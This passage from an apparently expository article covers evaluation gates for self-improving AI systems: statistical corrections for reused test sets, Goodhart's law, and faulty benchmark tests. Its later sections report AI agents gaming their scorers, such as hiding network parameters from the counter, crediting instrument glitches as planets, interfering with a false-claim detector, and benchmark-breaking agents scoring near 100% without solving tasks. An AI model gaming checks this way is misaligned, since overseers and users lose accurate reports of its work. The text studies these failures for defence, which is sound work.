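If each round has eight candidates and there have been two promotions before round 10, those promotions could have happened in any two of the nine earlier rounds, which gives 36 possibilities. For each of these, any of the eight candidates could have been promoted in each of the two rounds, which gives 64 combinations. Multiplying 36 by 64 gives 2,304 possible histories. With eight new candidates in each, there are 18,432 possible comparisons, and each gets an equal share of the budget.

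The correction for multiple comparisons counts every comparison that could have taken place, including those that never did. For a given set of development data and random choices, the proposer's next candidates depend only on the decisions it has received. In principle, somebody could therefore list what it would submit after every possible sequence of decisions before anyone looked at the evaluation tasks. Every comparison on that list would be an ordinary test of a candidate that nobody had fitted to those tasks. The real run follows one path through the list, so if the chance of an error anywhere on the list is at most 5%, the chance of an error on that path is also at most 5%.

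Sun and colleagues' version uses half of each budget for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The table shows how many tasks a candidate must win if it loses none.

| Round | Earlier promotions | Wins needed with eight candidates per round | Wins needed with one candidate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 10 | 2 | 30 | 21 |

Promotions raise the passing threshold much faster than rejections do, because each promotion adds to the number of possible histories. The last column applies if the proposer picks its best candidate on development data and submits only that one. Submitting one candidate lowers the threshold considerably, so a team with plenty of development tasks should probably do this.

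For the coding agent, 200 tasks would soon be too few. In round 10, after two promotions, a candidate that differed from the incumbent on 26 tasks could not pass even if it won all 26. The evaluation would need about 830 tasks in round 1 and about 2,400 in round 10 to give a candidate with a true five-point gain an 80% chance of passing, compared with 320 for a single ordinary test.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rules with score thresholds, the threshold has to rise at roughly this rate. Their proof uses a proposer that learns only whether each candidate was promoted. It pairs a useless change with a small real improvement, which is sized so that the gate promotes the pair only if the useless change happens to raise the score on the evaluation tasks. Each promotion therefore identifies one lucky change. After enough promotions, the proposer submits another copy of all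 the lucky changes together, and the gate promotes a candidate with no real advantage. The proof assumes idealised numerical scores instead of passes and failures, and few real proposers would be this adversarial. But it shows that hiding the scores isn't enough if the gate's threshold stays too low.

### No false promotions, but a similar final result

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on one classification task. The goal was to predict whether a piece of forest has a particular type of tree cover, using features such as elevation and soil. In each round, a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to the settings of a conventional classifier. They ran 200 rounds with each of 30 random seeds. They counted a promotion as false if it did not improve the classifier's performance on another 50,000 examples that no gate used.

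The table shows the totals over 30 runs and the average improvement from start to finish, in percentage points.

| Rule for promotion | False / all promotions, 2,000 examples | Final gain | False / all promotions, 10,000 examples | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of the round, if above the incumbent's | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| Test at 5% for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
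| 5% divided over 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 examples, almost a fifth of the simple rule's promotions were false, yet its final gain was nearly the same as REUSE's. The false promotions may have done little damage. The worst one under the simple rule lost 0.89 points, and the loop had plenty of rounds left to find real improvements.

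The near-tie doesn't show the effect of the gate alone, though, because REUSE also searched differently. It improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it only once it looked clearly better there. In ten further runs, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that submitted a candidate in every round. That version made one promotion per run instead of about three, and again none were false.

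Four runs also have a large effect on the REUSE average. They gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, while the other 26 REUSE runs averaged 6.5 and no run under any other rule gained more than 7.44. The median run gained 6.9 points with REUSE and 7.2 with the simple rule. The four largest gains may be due more to the different search than to the stricter test.

In a cleaner comparison, they ran REUSE's search ten times with the final test and ten times without it, after weakening the development screen so that more bad candidates got through. With the test, the gate promoted 47 candidates, all of them real improvements, and rejected all nine that were no better than the incumbent. Without it, the search made six false promotions, the worst of which lowered performance by 0.56 points. The final gains did not differ significantly.

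On this task, false promotions seem to have done little harm to the final accuracy. The search covered only about ten settings, and a later change could overwrite a bad one. An agent's prompt or memory may be harder to correct, since new instructions are added to old ones. In ZayxShawn's experiment with no large improvement to find, keeping lucky edits hurt the smallest model but left the largest no worse than it started. The harm probably depends on how many real improvements remain and how easily a bad change can spoil the system.

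Even when a false promotion doesn't make the system worse, users have to adapt to a new version, the team may build on an idea that never worked, and its record of progress is wrong. REUSE provides a more reliable record because it can calculate a guaranteed minimum improvement over the original system. With 2,000 examples, comparing the final version directly with the original gave an average minimum of 3.1 points. Adding up the minimums for each promotion gave only 0.9 points, because each one needed its own margin for error.

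### Is a limit for each candidate enough?

ZayxShawn acknowledges that the 5% limit in PACE, his betting gate, applies to each candidate separately, not to the whole run, but argues that it controls the effects of reuse well enough in practice. In one setting of his experiments, a correction across rounds did worse because it was so strict that it missed the only real improvement.

Sun and colleagues object that reusing the evaluation breaks an assumption behind even the 5% limit for a single candidate. The bet is fair only if a worthless candidate is as likely to lose as to win a task where its result differs from the baseline's. The candidate made of 20 lucky rewordings wins every such task, so the bet on it is not fair. ZayxShawn's proof remains correct for a candidate that nobody has fitted to the tasks, but the proposer in a loop may not produce such candidates.

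The experiment on forest data gives ZayxShawn some support. Sun and colleagues didn't run PACE, but their similar test, at 5% for each candidate, made only four false promotions in 30 runs with 2,000 examples. The rule that divided 5% over 1,600 tests made none, even though its proposer saw all the scores. This rule corrected for picking the luckiest candidate and for testing repeatedly, but not for building candidates from earlier results. Any overfitting was too weak to get a worthless candidate past it.

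An agent would be a harder case because its results vary between runs, so its proposer could resubmit a rejected candidate and get a new chance to pass each time. The forest classifier gave exactly the same answers whenever the loop proposed the same settings again, so a rejected candidate couldn't pass by having a luckier run. For a short loop whose changes are easy to undo, a limit for each candidate is probably good enough. A team that wants to claim that every promotion over hundreds of rounds was a real improvement needs a guarantee for the whole run.

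### Why reuse often does less harm than expected

Machine-learning researchers have used the same public test sets for years, often making hundreds of attempts to beat the best score, which in theory could have made the scores meaningless. Bertran and colleagues review two studies from 2019 that looked for this problem. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but the improvements from one model to the next largely carried over. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

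The results on new images cast more doubt on a gate with a fixed minimum score than on one that compares versions. If every model loses several points on new data, a candidate that barely reached 80% on the old test may score below 80% on the new data, even though it is still better than the incumbent.

Bertran and colleagues then tested AI agents directly. Agents based on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, and saw a validation score after each attempt. Some made several hundred attempts. The validation scores throughout stayed close to the models' scores on a hidden set.

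They suspected that successful strategies are too simple to contain much information about particular validation examples. To check, they had another agent summarise each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but not the validation set. At 38 of the 41 points where the original agent had improved its score, the new agent scored higher or came within 5%. On all eight tasks, agents given only one bit of feedback also did at least as well as those given full scores. Apparently, much of the useful feedback was just whether a fairly large change had worked.

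The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden result, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a 128-token summary. A rule that flagged any result the new agent couldn't reproduce caught all 38 cases, but it also flagged 6 of the other 64.

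A team could use this to check its own upgrades. If an engineer can describe a change in a few sentences, and a fresh agent can rebuild it from that description without seeing the evaluation results, the gain is less likely to come from quirks of the tasks. The check is weaker if the agent saw the validation data in its original training, which Bertran and colleagues consider unlikely in their experiments but can't rule out.

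These findings conflict less with those of Sun and colleagues than they seem to. Researchers studying overfitting usually check whether the best system's score is inflated, while a gate is used to judge whether each change is an improvement. In the forest experiment with 2,000 examples, the simple rule's test set overstated the total gain by 0.43 points out of roughly seven. That is mild overfitting by the usual standard, but 75 of the rule's 390 promotions were false.

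The size of the test also matters, because large effects are easier to distinguish from luck on a large test. Bertran and colleagues used between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples for most tasks, while ZayxShawn's loop reused 40 problems and the coding agent has 200. Bertran and colleagues also cite a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider, Bischl and Feurer of methods that automatically tune a model's settings, which found that overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that the chosen settings did worse than simple defaults.

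### Submitting only the best variant

The luckiest candidate can also win when only one reaches the gate, because a proposer can test many variants privately and submit the one with the highest score. Only one test is then recorded.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The researchers found that some companies could test several private variants without publishing all the scores. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

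To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

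If a company submitted 27 identical models with margins of error that wide, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Simulations by Singh and colleagues suggest a larger advantage, but their figures are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. The simulated variants also differed in true quality, so part of that advantage came from finding a better model.

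LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed the larger figure, writing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder, it also denied that submitting several variants automatically gives a company an advantage, and pointed out that it ranks only the model the company finally releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this unconvincing, because a company could still use the private scores to choose which model to release.

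Whether the operators' policy solves the problem depends on which votes count toward the published score. If the score includes the votes that led the company to choose that model, it is probably too high. If the released model is scored only on new votes, luck in the earlier votes no longer raises its score, and any remaining advantage comes from choosing a better model. Users benefit from that kind of selection, although a competitor with only one submission could fairly complain about it.

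Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every result, including results for private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. A team with an internal gate can do much the same by logging every run on the evaluation tasks, whoever starts it. Otherwise, a proposer could privately test 27 worthless variants on those tasks and have about a 75% chance of finding at least one that passes at the 5% level. If the proposer instead tests the variants on separate development tasks and submits only the best, the team can treat that candidate's evaluation as a single test.

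## When the score and the goal come apart

A candidate can beat a strong baseline on fresh tasks, by more than luck would explain, and still be no better for users. This happens when the evaluator is wrong, even if nobody exploits the error. The candidate may happen to do something that a test requires but the task never mentioned, or it may happen to write the long answers that a judging model scores higher.

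### How much of a measured gain is real

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe the simplest case as *M* = *G* + random error, where *M* is the measured value and *G* is the true value. In a gate, *M* is the measured gain and *G* is the true gain.

Suppose that, across all the candidates a team tests, true gains and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same variance. A measured gain of ten points then implies an expected true gain of five:

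E[*G* | *M* = 10] = σ²(*G*) / (σ²(*G*) + σ²(error)) × 10 = ½ × 10 = 5

A candidate gets a high score partly because it is good and partly because the evaluator errs in its favour. If true gains and evaluator errors have equal variances, each accounts for half of the measured gain on average. When both standard deviations are five points, about 8% of the candidates that show a ten-point gain are worse than the incumbent. Yet this evaluator would look acceptable in most validation studies, because its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the true gains.

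Manheim and Garrabrant note that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. But a team can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule and calls this probably the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. The correction can change which candidate wins. For example, a ten-point gain measured by the judge above shrinks to five points after correction, while an eight-point gain measured by test code shrinks only to 6.4 if the variance of the code's errors is a quarter of the variance of the true gains.

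To make the correction, the team needs to know how large the errors are and how good its proposals usually are. It can estimate the size of the errors by examining some past candidates more carefully. If its proposals make the agent four points worse on average, a measured gain of ten points implies a true gain of only three.

### The errors that selection finds

When errors in the score are normally distributed, choosing the candidate with the highest score still tends to yield a better one, though the improvement is smaller than it seems. Rare, large errors make this method less reliable.

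Suppose a judge measures 99 of every 100 candidates exactly but gives the other one 30 extra points for its style. True gains again have a standard deviation of five points. The chance that at least one candidate gets the extra points is about 10% if a proposer submits ten candidates and 63% if it submits 100. Even among 100 candidates, the best of the others would typically show a gain of only 12 or 13 points, so a candidate with the extra points will almost always rank first, although the true gain of such candidates averages zero.

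*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that, among the top scores, a higher score goes with a *lower* true value if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true values. If the errors are normally distributed, the model produces only a weak form of Goodhart's law.

Average agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's strength. The judge in the example is right about 99% of candidates, and a team that checked 50 of them at random would have a 60% chance of finding no mistake. An evaluator's strength depends on how large its errors are on the candidates that selection favours. A team can estimate this by reassessing the highest-scoring candidates with a slower, more careful method. A *weak evaluator* often gives high scores to work that fails the target, even if it judges ordinary work well.

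### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant call the arithmetic above *regressional* failure. They describe three other ways in which a measure can come apart from a goal.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes candidates outside the range where the measure worked. A team may notice that its agent's smaller patches tend to be better and start scoring smaller patches higher. This works while it separates tidy patches from sprawling ones, but the candidate that writes the smallest patches may be leaving out error handling. The same can happen near the top of a test set. Solving more tasks usually requires more skill, but once candidates solve nearly all the sound tasks, most of the remaining tasks have faulty tests. A higher score may then come from guessing what those tests accept.

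*Causal* failure occurs when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. Suppose versions of an agent that ran tests more often also solved more tasks, because better models do both. If an engineer edits the prompt to require more test runs, the agent will run more tests but solve no more tasks.

In *adversarial* failure, an agent with goals of its own manipulates the measure, which is a form of gaming.

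The best-known experiments used *reward models*, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues compared a learned reward model with a "gold" score that stood in for real quality. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, true quality first rises, then falls if optimisation against the learned score goes far enough. Gao and colleagues cautioned against extrapolating from their curves because their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately.

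*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several examples of loops in which the evaluator changes along with the system. Code reviews written by a model became more favourable while the code got worse. Task generators and solvers that developed together increasingly agreed on wrong answers. Graders also became more permissive without any gain in ability, which would make a later candidate score higher than an earlier one of the same quality.

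### Tests that reject correct work

Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the most reliable evaluators, followed by running code against tests, models acting as judges, and a model's own confidence. They observe that systems with higher-ranked evaluators tend to show stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Tests rank second, but they can still be wrong about a large share of tasks.

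OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. They were the ones that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem asked for a program that draws code diagrams to read Python type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct solution with a different name failed.
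- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One mathematics problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass, since models would usually have solved those problems and OpenAI would not have selected them.

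Faults like these matter more when they don't affect every model equally. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested had been trained on some of the problems or solutions, which helped them pass tests with unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it remembered the release notes for a later version of the software, which named a parameter that the tests required. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the benchmark's best score over the previous six months.

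OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents then reviewed tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and this review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). A separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

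The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little. Engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

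### Tests that accept incorrect work

Overly strict tests mostly lead a gate to reject good candidates. Tests that check too little are the more likely cause of false promotions.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study of 449 tasks in which a program generated tests for each reported bug. Among the patches that passed these tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 (22%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33%) failed a withheld evaluation. The withheld tests may have been too strict in places, so the true share of bad patches could be lower. Both models are also old.

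Running the right tests helps only partly. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and recorded the first test that each agent ran and passed. When that test was in the file with the benchmark's hidden tests, the agent's patch passed the hidden tests 72% of the time. The rest presumably failed because the agent's copy of the file did not yet include the tests for the new fix. When the first test passed was another one from the repository, 60% of patches passed the hidden tests.

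A repository's existing tests were written for its existing code and often don't run the code an agent adds. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python changes, the tests ran none of the changed lines, so passing them gave almost no evidence about the change itself.

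This also affects agents that rewrite their own harness. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made rewrites that changed an agent's behaviour and found that the repository's tests rejected only 25.3% of them. They then searched automatically for small sets of tests sensitive to such changes. These sets rejected 59.9% of the rewrites that changed behaviour and 4.0% of those that didn't. A change in behaviour can be an improvement, so these figures measure how often the tests detect a change, not how often rejecting it is correct.

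### Tests an agent writes for itself

If the existing tests don't cover a change, the agent that made it can write new ones. Agents do this well by one common measure, *mutation testing*, which inserts small faults into a program and counts how many the tests catch. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for tests written by people.

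Mutation testing treats the current program as correct. Suppose an agent writes a function that rounds prices down when it should round to the nearest cent, then writes a test that expects the function's result. The test will score well because it catches changes to the rounding, but it will also fail if someone fixes the bug. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which tests written by language models often recorded what the code did instead of what it should do. Such tests can catch accidental changes in a later upgrade, but they are poor evidence that the first version was right.

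In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent edits both its program and its tests over ten rounds. Seven models wrote programs to play five Atari games. After each round, the researchers measured how well the program played, using an evaluation the agent never saw.

All 35 programs, one for each combination of model and game, ended with a score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests. Yet 15 of them played worse than random button presses. GPT-5.5's programs got perfect scores on its own tests for every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored no points, and Pong, where it lost every point.

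The comparison with random play makes some results sound worse than they are. Six of the 15 were Pong programs that scored −21.0, the lowest possible score, which is just 0.3 points below random play's −20.7. The hidden evaluation also changed how the games responded without the agents' knowledge, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action. The agents' tests might have predicted performance better if conditions had stayed the same. Still, deployed software often meets conditions that its developers didn't test, and a perfect test score didn't indicate how a program would perform under them.

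Some agents never found a good strategy, and others found one and then lost it. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program reached a score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The program passed nearly all of the agent's own tests throughout the run.

Simple rules for the tests did not fix this. In one version of the Breakout experiment, the agent could only make its tests stricter, but a stricter test could still be no more relevant. In another, its program had to beat a trivial baseline, which it could do while playing worse than its predecessor. Under each rule, four of the six models had lower final scores than they did with no rule.

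Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit for any gate that uses only what the agent can see. Let α be its rate of false rejections and β its rate of false acceptances. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities of seeing the same evidence from a sound candidate and from one that has got worse. If sound candidates pass their own tests 98% of the time and worse ones 95% of the time, and the gate sees only the result, TV is 0.03. The two error rates then add up to at least 97%, whatever rule the gate uses.

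The agents' own tests were of some use in practice. A smaller comparison used four models and equal numbers of proposals. In it, a gate that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a rejection raised the average final score on Breakout from 7.7 to 13.9. A gate that compared the two versions on hidden games reached 15.4. Its advantage was larger in the main experiment, but it could also be wrong. In one run it approved an update because the gate's own score rose from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score in the separate evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

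### Models and people as judges

Many tasks have no test code, so teams often ask a model to judge the answers. Before using judges in their gate for document-based systems, Zeloni and colleagues tested how well two of them could recognise answers that the source documents didn't support, using 1,200 answers from 12 datasets. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen supported answer higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing would give 0.5.

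As judges, GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.603 and GPT-4o scored 0.783. The weaker judge's output showed no sign of trouble, since it always followed the required format and its explanations sounded plausible. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 0.62 on legal contracts to 0.88 on a set of expert questions, so a team that tested it only on the expert questions would badly overestimate its accuracy on contracts.

Both judges are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The reference labels also came from language models calibrated against human labels, so errors in those labels may explain some of the disagreement. Zeloni and colleagues conclude that a team should check its judge again for each new use. They ask for at least 100 examples labelled independently by two people, and treat the agreement between those two people as the upper limit for the judge's performance.

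People can be weak evaluators too, even when they are careful. Three experts independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty tests before OpenAI released it, yet the later audit still found at least 82. Readers who can't check an answer may judge it by whether it sounds confident or agrees with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered users, although people who tried it in tests had seemed to like it. A hurried user may approve a coding agent's polite, assured summary of work it didn't do, which an expert reviewer might catch.

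### When the errors cancel

A weak evaluator can still be useful for comparing two versions if it treats both the same way. If a faulty test rejects every solution, the candidate and the incumbent both fail that task, so it has no effect on the comparison. The main drawback is that fewer usable tasks remain. If 30% of tasks are broken in this way, a team that needs 320 sound tasks has to run about 460. When a gate requires a fixed minimum score instead, the broken tasks count against the candidate.

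Whether the errors cancel depends on what the upgrade changes. If a team rewrites the harness and keeps the same model, both versions have memorized the same release notes, so that source of error largely cancels. If the team switches to a newer model, the candidate may have memorized more of the solutions than the baseline.

Answer length shows the difference clearly. Suppose the 200 tasks ask for written answers and a model judges them. It passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The incumbent answers 60% of tasks correctly, so its score is

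0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

The table compares it with three candidates. The first has a better search tool. The other two write longer answers, which make mistakes harder to spot, so the judge passes 45% of their wrong answers instead of 30%.

| Version | Correct answers | Wrong answers that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60% | 30% | 66% |
| Better search tool | 65% | 30% | 69% |
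| Longer answers, no more accurate | 60% | 45% | 72% |
| Longer answers, less accurate | 55% | 45% | 70% |

With the search tool, the judge's errors shrink a real gain of five points to three, but the score still shows an improvement. With longer answers, the errors create an apparent gain of six points where there is no real one. As a result, a candidate that is five points worse than the incumbent scores higher than the one that is five points better. Accuracy could fall to 47% before the longer answers lost their lead. Adding more tasks would not correct the judge's errors and would only make the team more certain of the wrong conclusion.

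The size of the effect is invented, but the bias towards longer answers is real. The work that introduced MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two widely used tests of chatbots, is cited by Chen and colleagues. It found that judging models favoured longer answers and agreed with people about 80% of the time. A team can't tell from the 80% figure whether its latest change has increased the errors.

To test whether the judge rewards length, the team can ask the incumbent to write longer answers without adding information, and enter that version as another baseline. If that version scores six points higher, the judge is rewarding length. That bias would also make the gate reject a useful change that shortened answers.

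Even an evaluator whose errors cancel out may be too weak to use. GPT-4.1 nano was only slightly better than chance at telling good answers from bad ones. If a judge passes correct answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, a real gain of five points looks like a gain of one. Detecting that one-point gain would take at least 8,000 tasks, and checking a few hundred answers by hand would probably be cheaper.

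A paired comparison makes such checks less work, because the result depends on the tasks where the two versions differ. In the coding agent example, engineers could review the candidate's 18 wins and 8 losses, provided they registered that review in advance. If six of the wins turn out to be patches that pass the tests but don't fix the problem, 12 wins and 8 losses remain. A candidate only as good as the baseline would do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so this candidate would fail. The engineers should also review a sample of the 112 tasks that both versions passed, since a lax test could have missed losses there.

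## How candidates game the gate

*Gaming* means raising the score by acting on the evaluation instead of improving on the target. It is defined by its effect, so it can happen without anyone intending it.

### Where gaming starts

Suppose a fault in the test code let through the six false wins that engineers found in the 200-task example. This could have happened in at least four ways:

- An automatic search tried hundreds of harness edits, and one of them happened to trigger the fault. The search kept that edit because it raised the score.
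- The model trained on tasks whose tests had a similar fault. Triggering it earned a reward, so the model learned to do it.
- The agent couldn't solve the tasks, worked out how the tests decided on a pass, and aimed for that.
- An engineer studied the failed tasks and adjusted the prompt until the agent got through their tests.

The gate receives the same 130 passes each time, so the registered rule, the baseline comparison and the sign test all give the same result. New tasks wouldn't reveal the problem if the same test code scored them. Finding the cause requires evidence other than the score, such as the agent's reasoning or the edit history.

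The harm a candidate does after promotion depends on why it gamed the gate. An edit that set off the fault by accident may do no harm in normal use. An agent that has learned to look for weak tests may also look for them among its users' tests and report that broken code works. When people tune a candidate to pass, they mostly just waste the upgrade, as when a company submits the luckiest of many private variants to a leaderboard.

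Many studies of self-improving systems skip the basic check of testing on new tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that only 60% of the 90 studies they examined reported results on tasks that had not been used to select changes. In a random sample coded by a human reader, the figure was 45%. They also mention a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, although the robot never succeeded at the target task.

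### Loopholes in the scoring code

The agents in Ganesan's research system exploited his scoring programs four times, usually within a single round of the search.

| Problem | Result with the loophole | Result without it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest neural network that adds 10-digit numbers | 1 parameter | 5 parameters | The agents disclosed it when asked about risks for reviewers |
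| Find a large quantum code on seven qubits | An unconfirmed code of size 25 ranked first | A confirmed code of size 24 | The scores looked wrong to Ganesan |
| Find new planets in telescope data | Credit for "planets" that blocked 5 to 12 times the star's light | These were instrument glitches | The scores looked wrong to Ganesan |
| The same search with a stricter scorer | Credit for 279 claims based on one or two dips in brightness | A later scorer requires three dips and caps weaker claims | An agent had written the plan in its notebook |

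The agents got the parameter count down to one in two and a half minutes by storing some of the network's numbers where the scorer didn't count them. In the quantum problem, the scorer gave too much partial credit for an unfinished answer. After several more corrections to the scorer, the planet search produced one unconfirmed planet candidate.

Of 104 recorded runs, 39 scored higher than the solution they started from. In eight of those 39, some or all of the gain came from scorer flaws that Ganesan later fixed, so about a fifth of the apparent improvements were at least partly false. These results come from one researcher using one model, on scorers he had written within a few days. He saw no attempt to read hidden data or escape the sandbox, but he didn't search the logs systematically for one.

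Other self-improving systems have also gamed their tests. Ganesan notes that the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, documented it hacking its own tests. One agent interfered with the signal meant to detect false claims about its tool use, which raised its score without fixing the problem. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI withdrew claims that its system had made code for graphics chips up to 100 times faster. The system had found a flaw in the company's evaluation, and when outside programmers reran some of the code, one measured a threefold slowdown.

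Public benchmarks have loopholes too. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to get high scores without doing the tasks. It solved none of them, yet it scored 100% on five benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of desktop computer use).

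*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the audit to ten benchmarks. Its tool got near-perfect scores on nine and found 219 flaws. Whole benchmarks were most often exposed because either the agent and the evaluator shared an environment, which let the agent alter the evaluation, or the evaluator relied on output that the agent could change. Patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when the tool searched for new ones, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the patched benchmarks.

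An ordinary candidate could use the exploits the tool found, because the researchers limited the tool to information and actions available to a model during a normal run. But they told it to look for exploits, so its scores don't measure how often an ordinary candidate would use one. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found that agents gamed certain research tasks in every run when they could see the scoring function, according to Buntz.

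A candidate that scored 100% this way would probably arouse suspicion, but one that exploited a flaw on only ten of the 200 tasks would look like a normal upgrade.

### Getting hold of the answers

A candidate that already has the answers can pass without exploiting a fault in the scoring code. *Contamination* means that the test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. It is usually unintentional, because training data includes much of the public internet. An agent can also look up an existing solution during the test.

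The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues cite a report on the model's public code page that about a quarter of its correct answers were copied from existing fixes, which were accessible in the test environment. If all those answers counted as failures, the score would be about 61%. Without access to the fixes, the model might have scored higher than that, because it could have solved some of those issues itself.

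When an agent looks up existing fixes, its benchmark score exaggerates how much it can help users. The issues in a benchmark are old and people have already fixed them, but a user's new bug usually has no fix to copy. Looking up a fix is not always cheating, since a programmer who finds that somebody has already repaired the same bug should use that repair.

A candidate with more recent training data may have memorized more of the test solutions than the incumbent, which can account for most of its lead. Suppose the solutions to 20 of the 200 tasks appeared online after the incumbent's training data ended but before the candidate's did. If the incumbent solves 12 of those tasks and the candidate has memorized all 20 solutions, the candidate gains an 8-task lead from them.

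| Tasks | Incumbent solves | Candidate solves | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with solutions the candidate has seen | 12 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| 180 others | 108 | 110 | 10 | 8 |
| All 200 | 120 | 130 | 18 | 8 |

Memorization accounts for eight tasks of the candidate's ten-task lead. On the other 180 tasks, the candidate has 10 wins and 8 losses, and a candidate only as good as the incumbent would do at least that well about 41% of the time. A team that knows when each solution became public can separate the tasks this way. The separation is harder if the training data included solutions to similar tasks, because the candidate may have partly learned a useful skill and partly memorized the answers.

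### Convincing the judge

When a model acts as judge, a candidate can raise its score by making its wrong answers more convincing. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. Zhou also compared each final answer with a reference solution, but never showed the result to the judge or used it in training.

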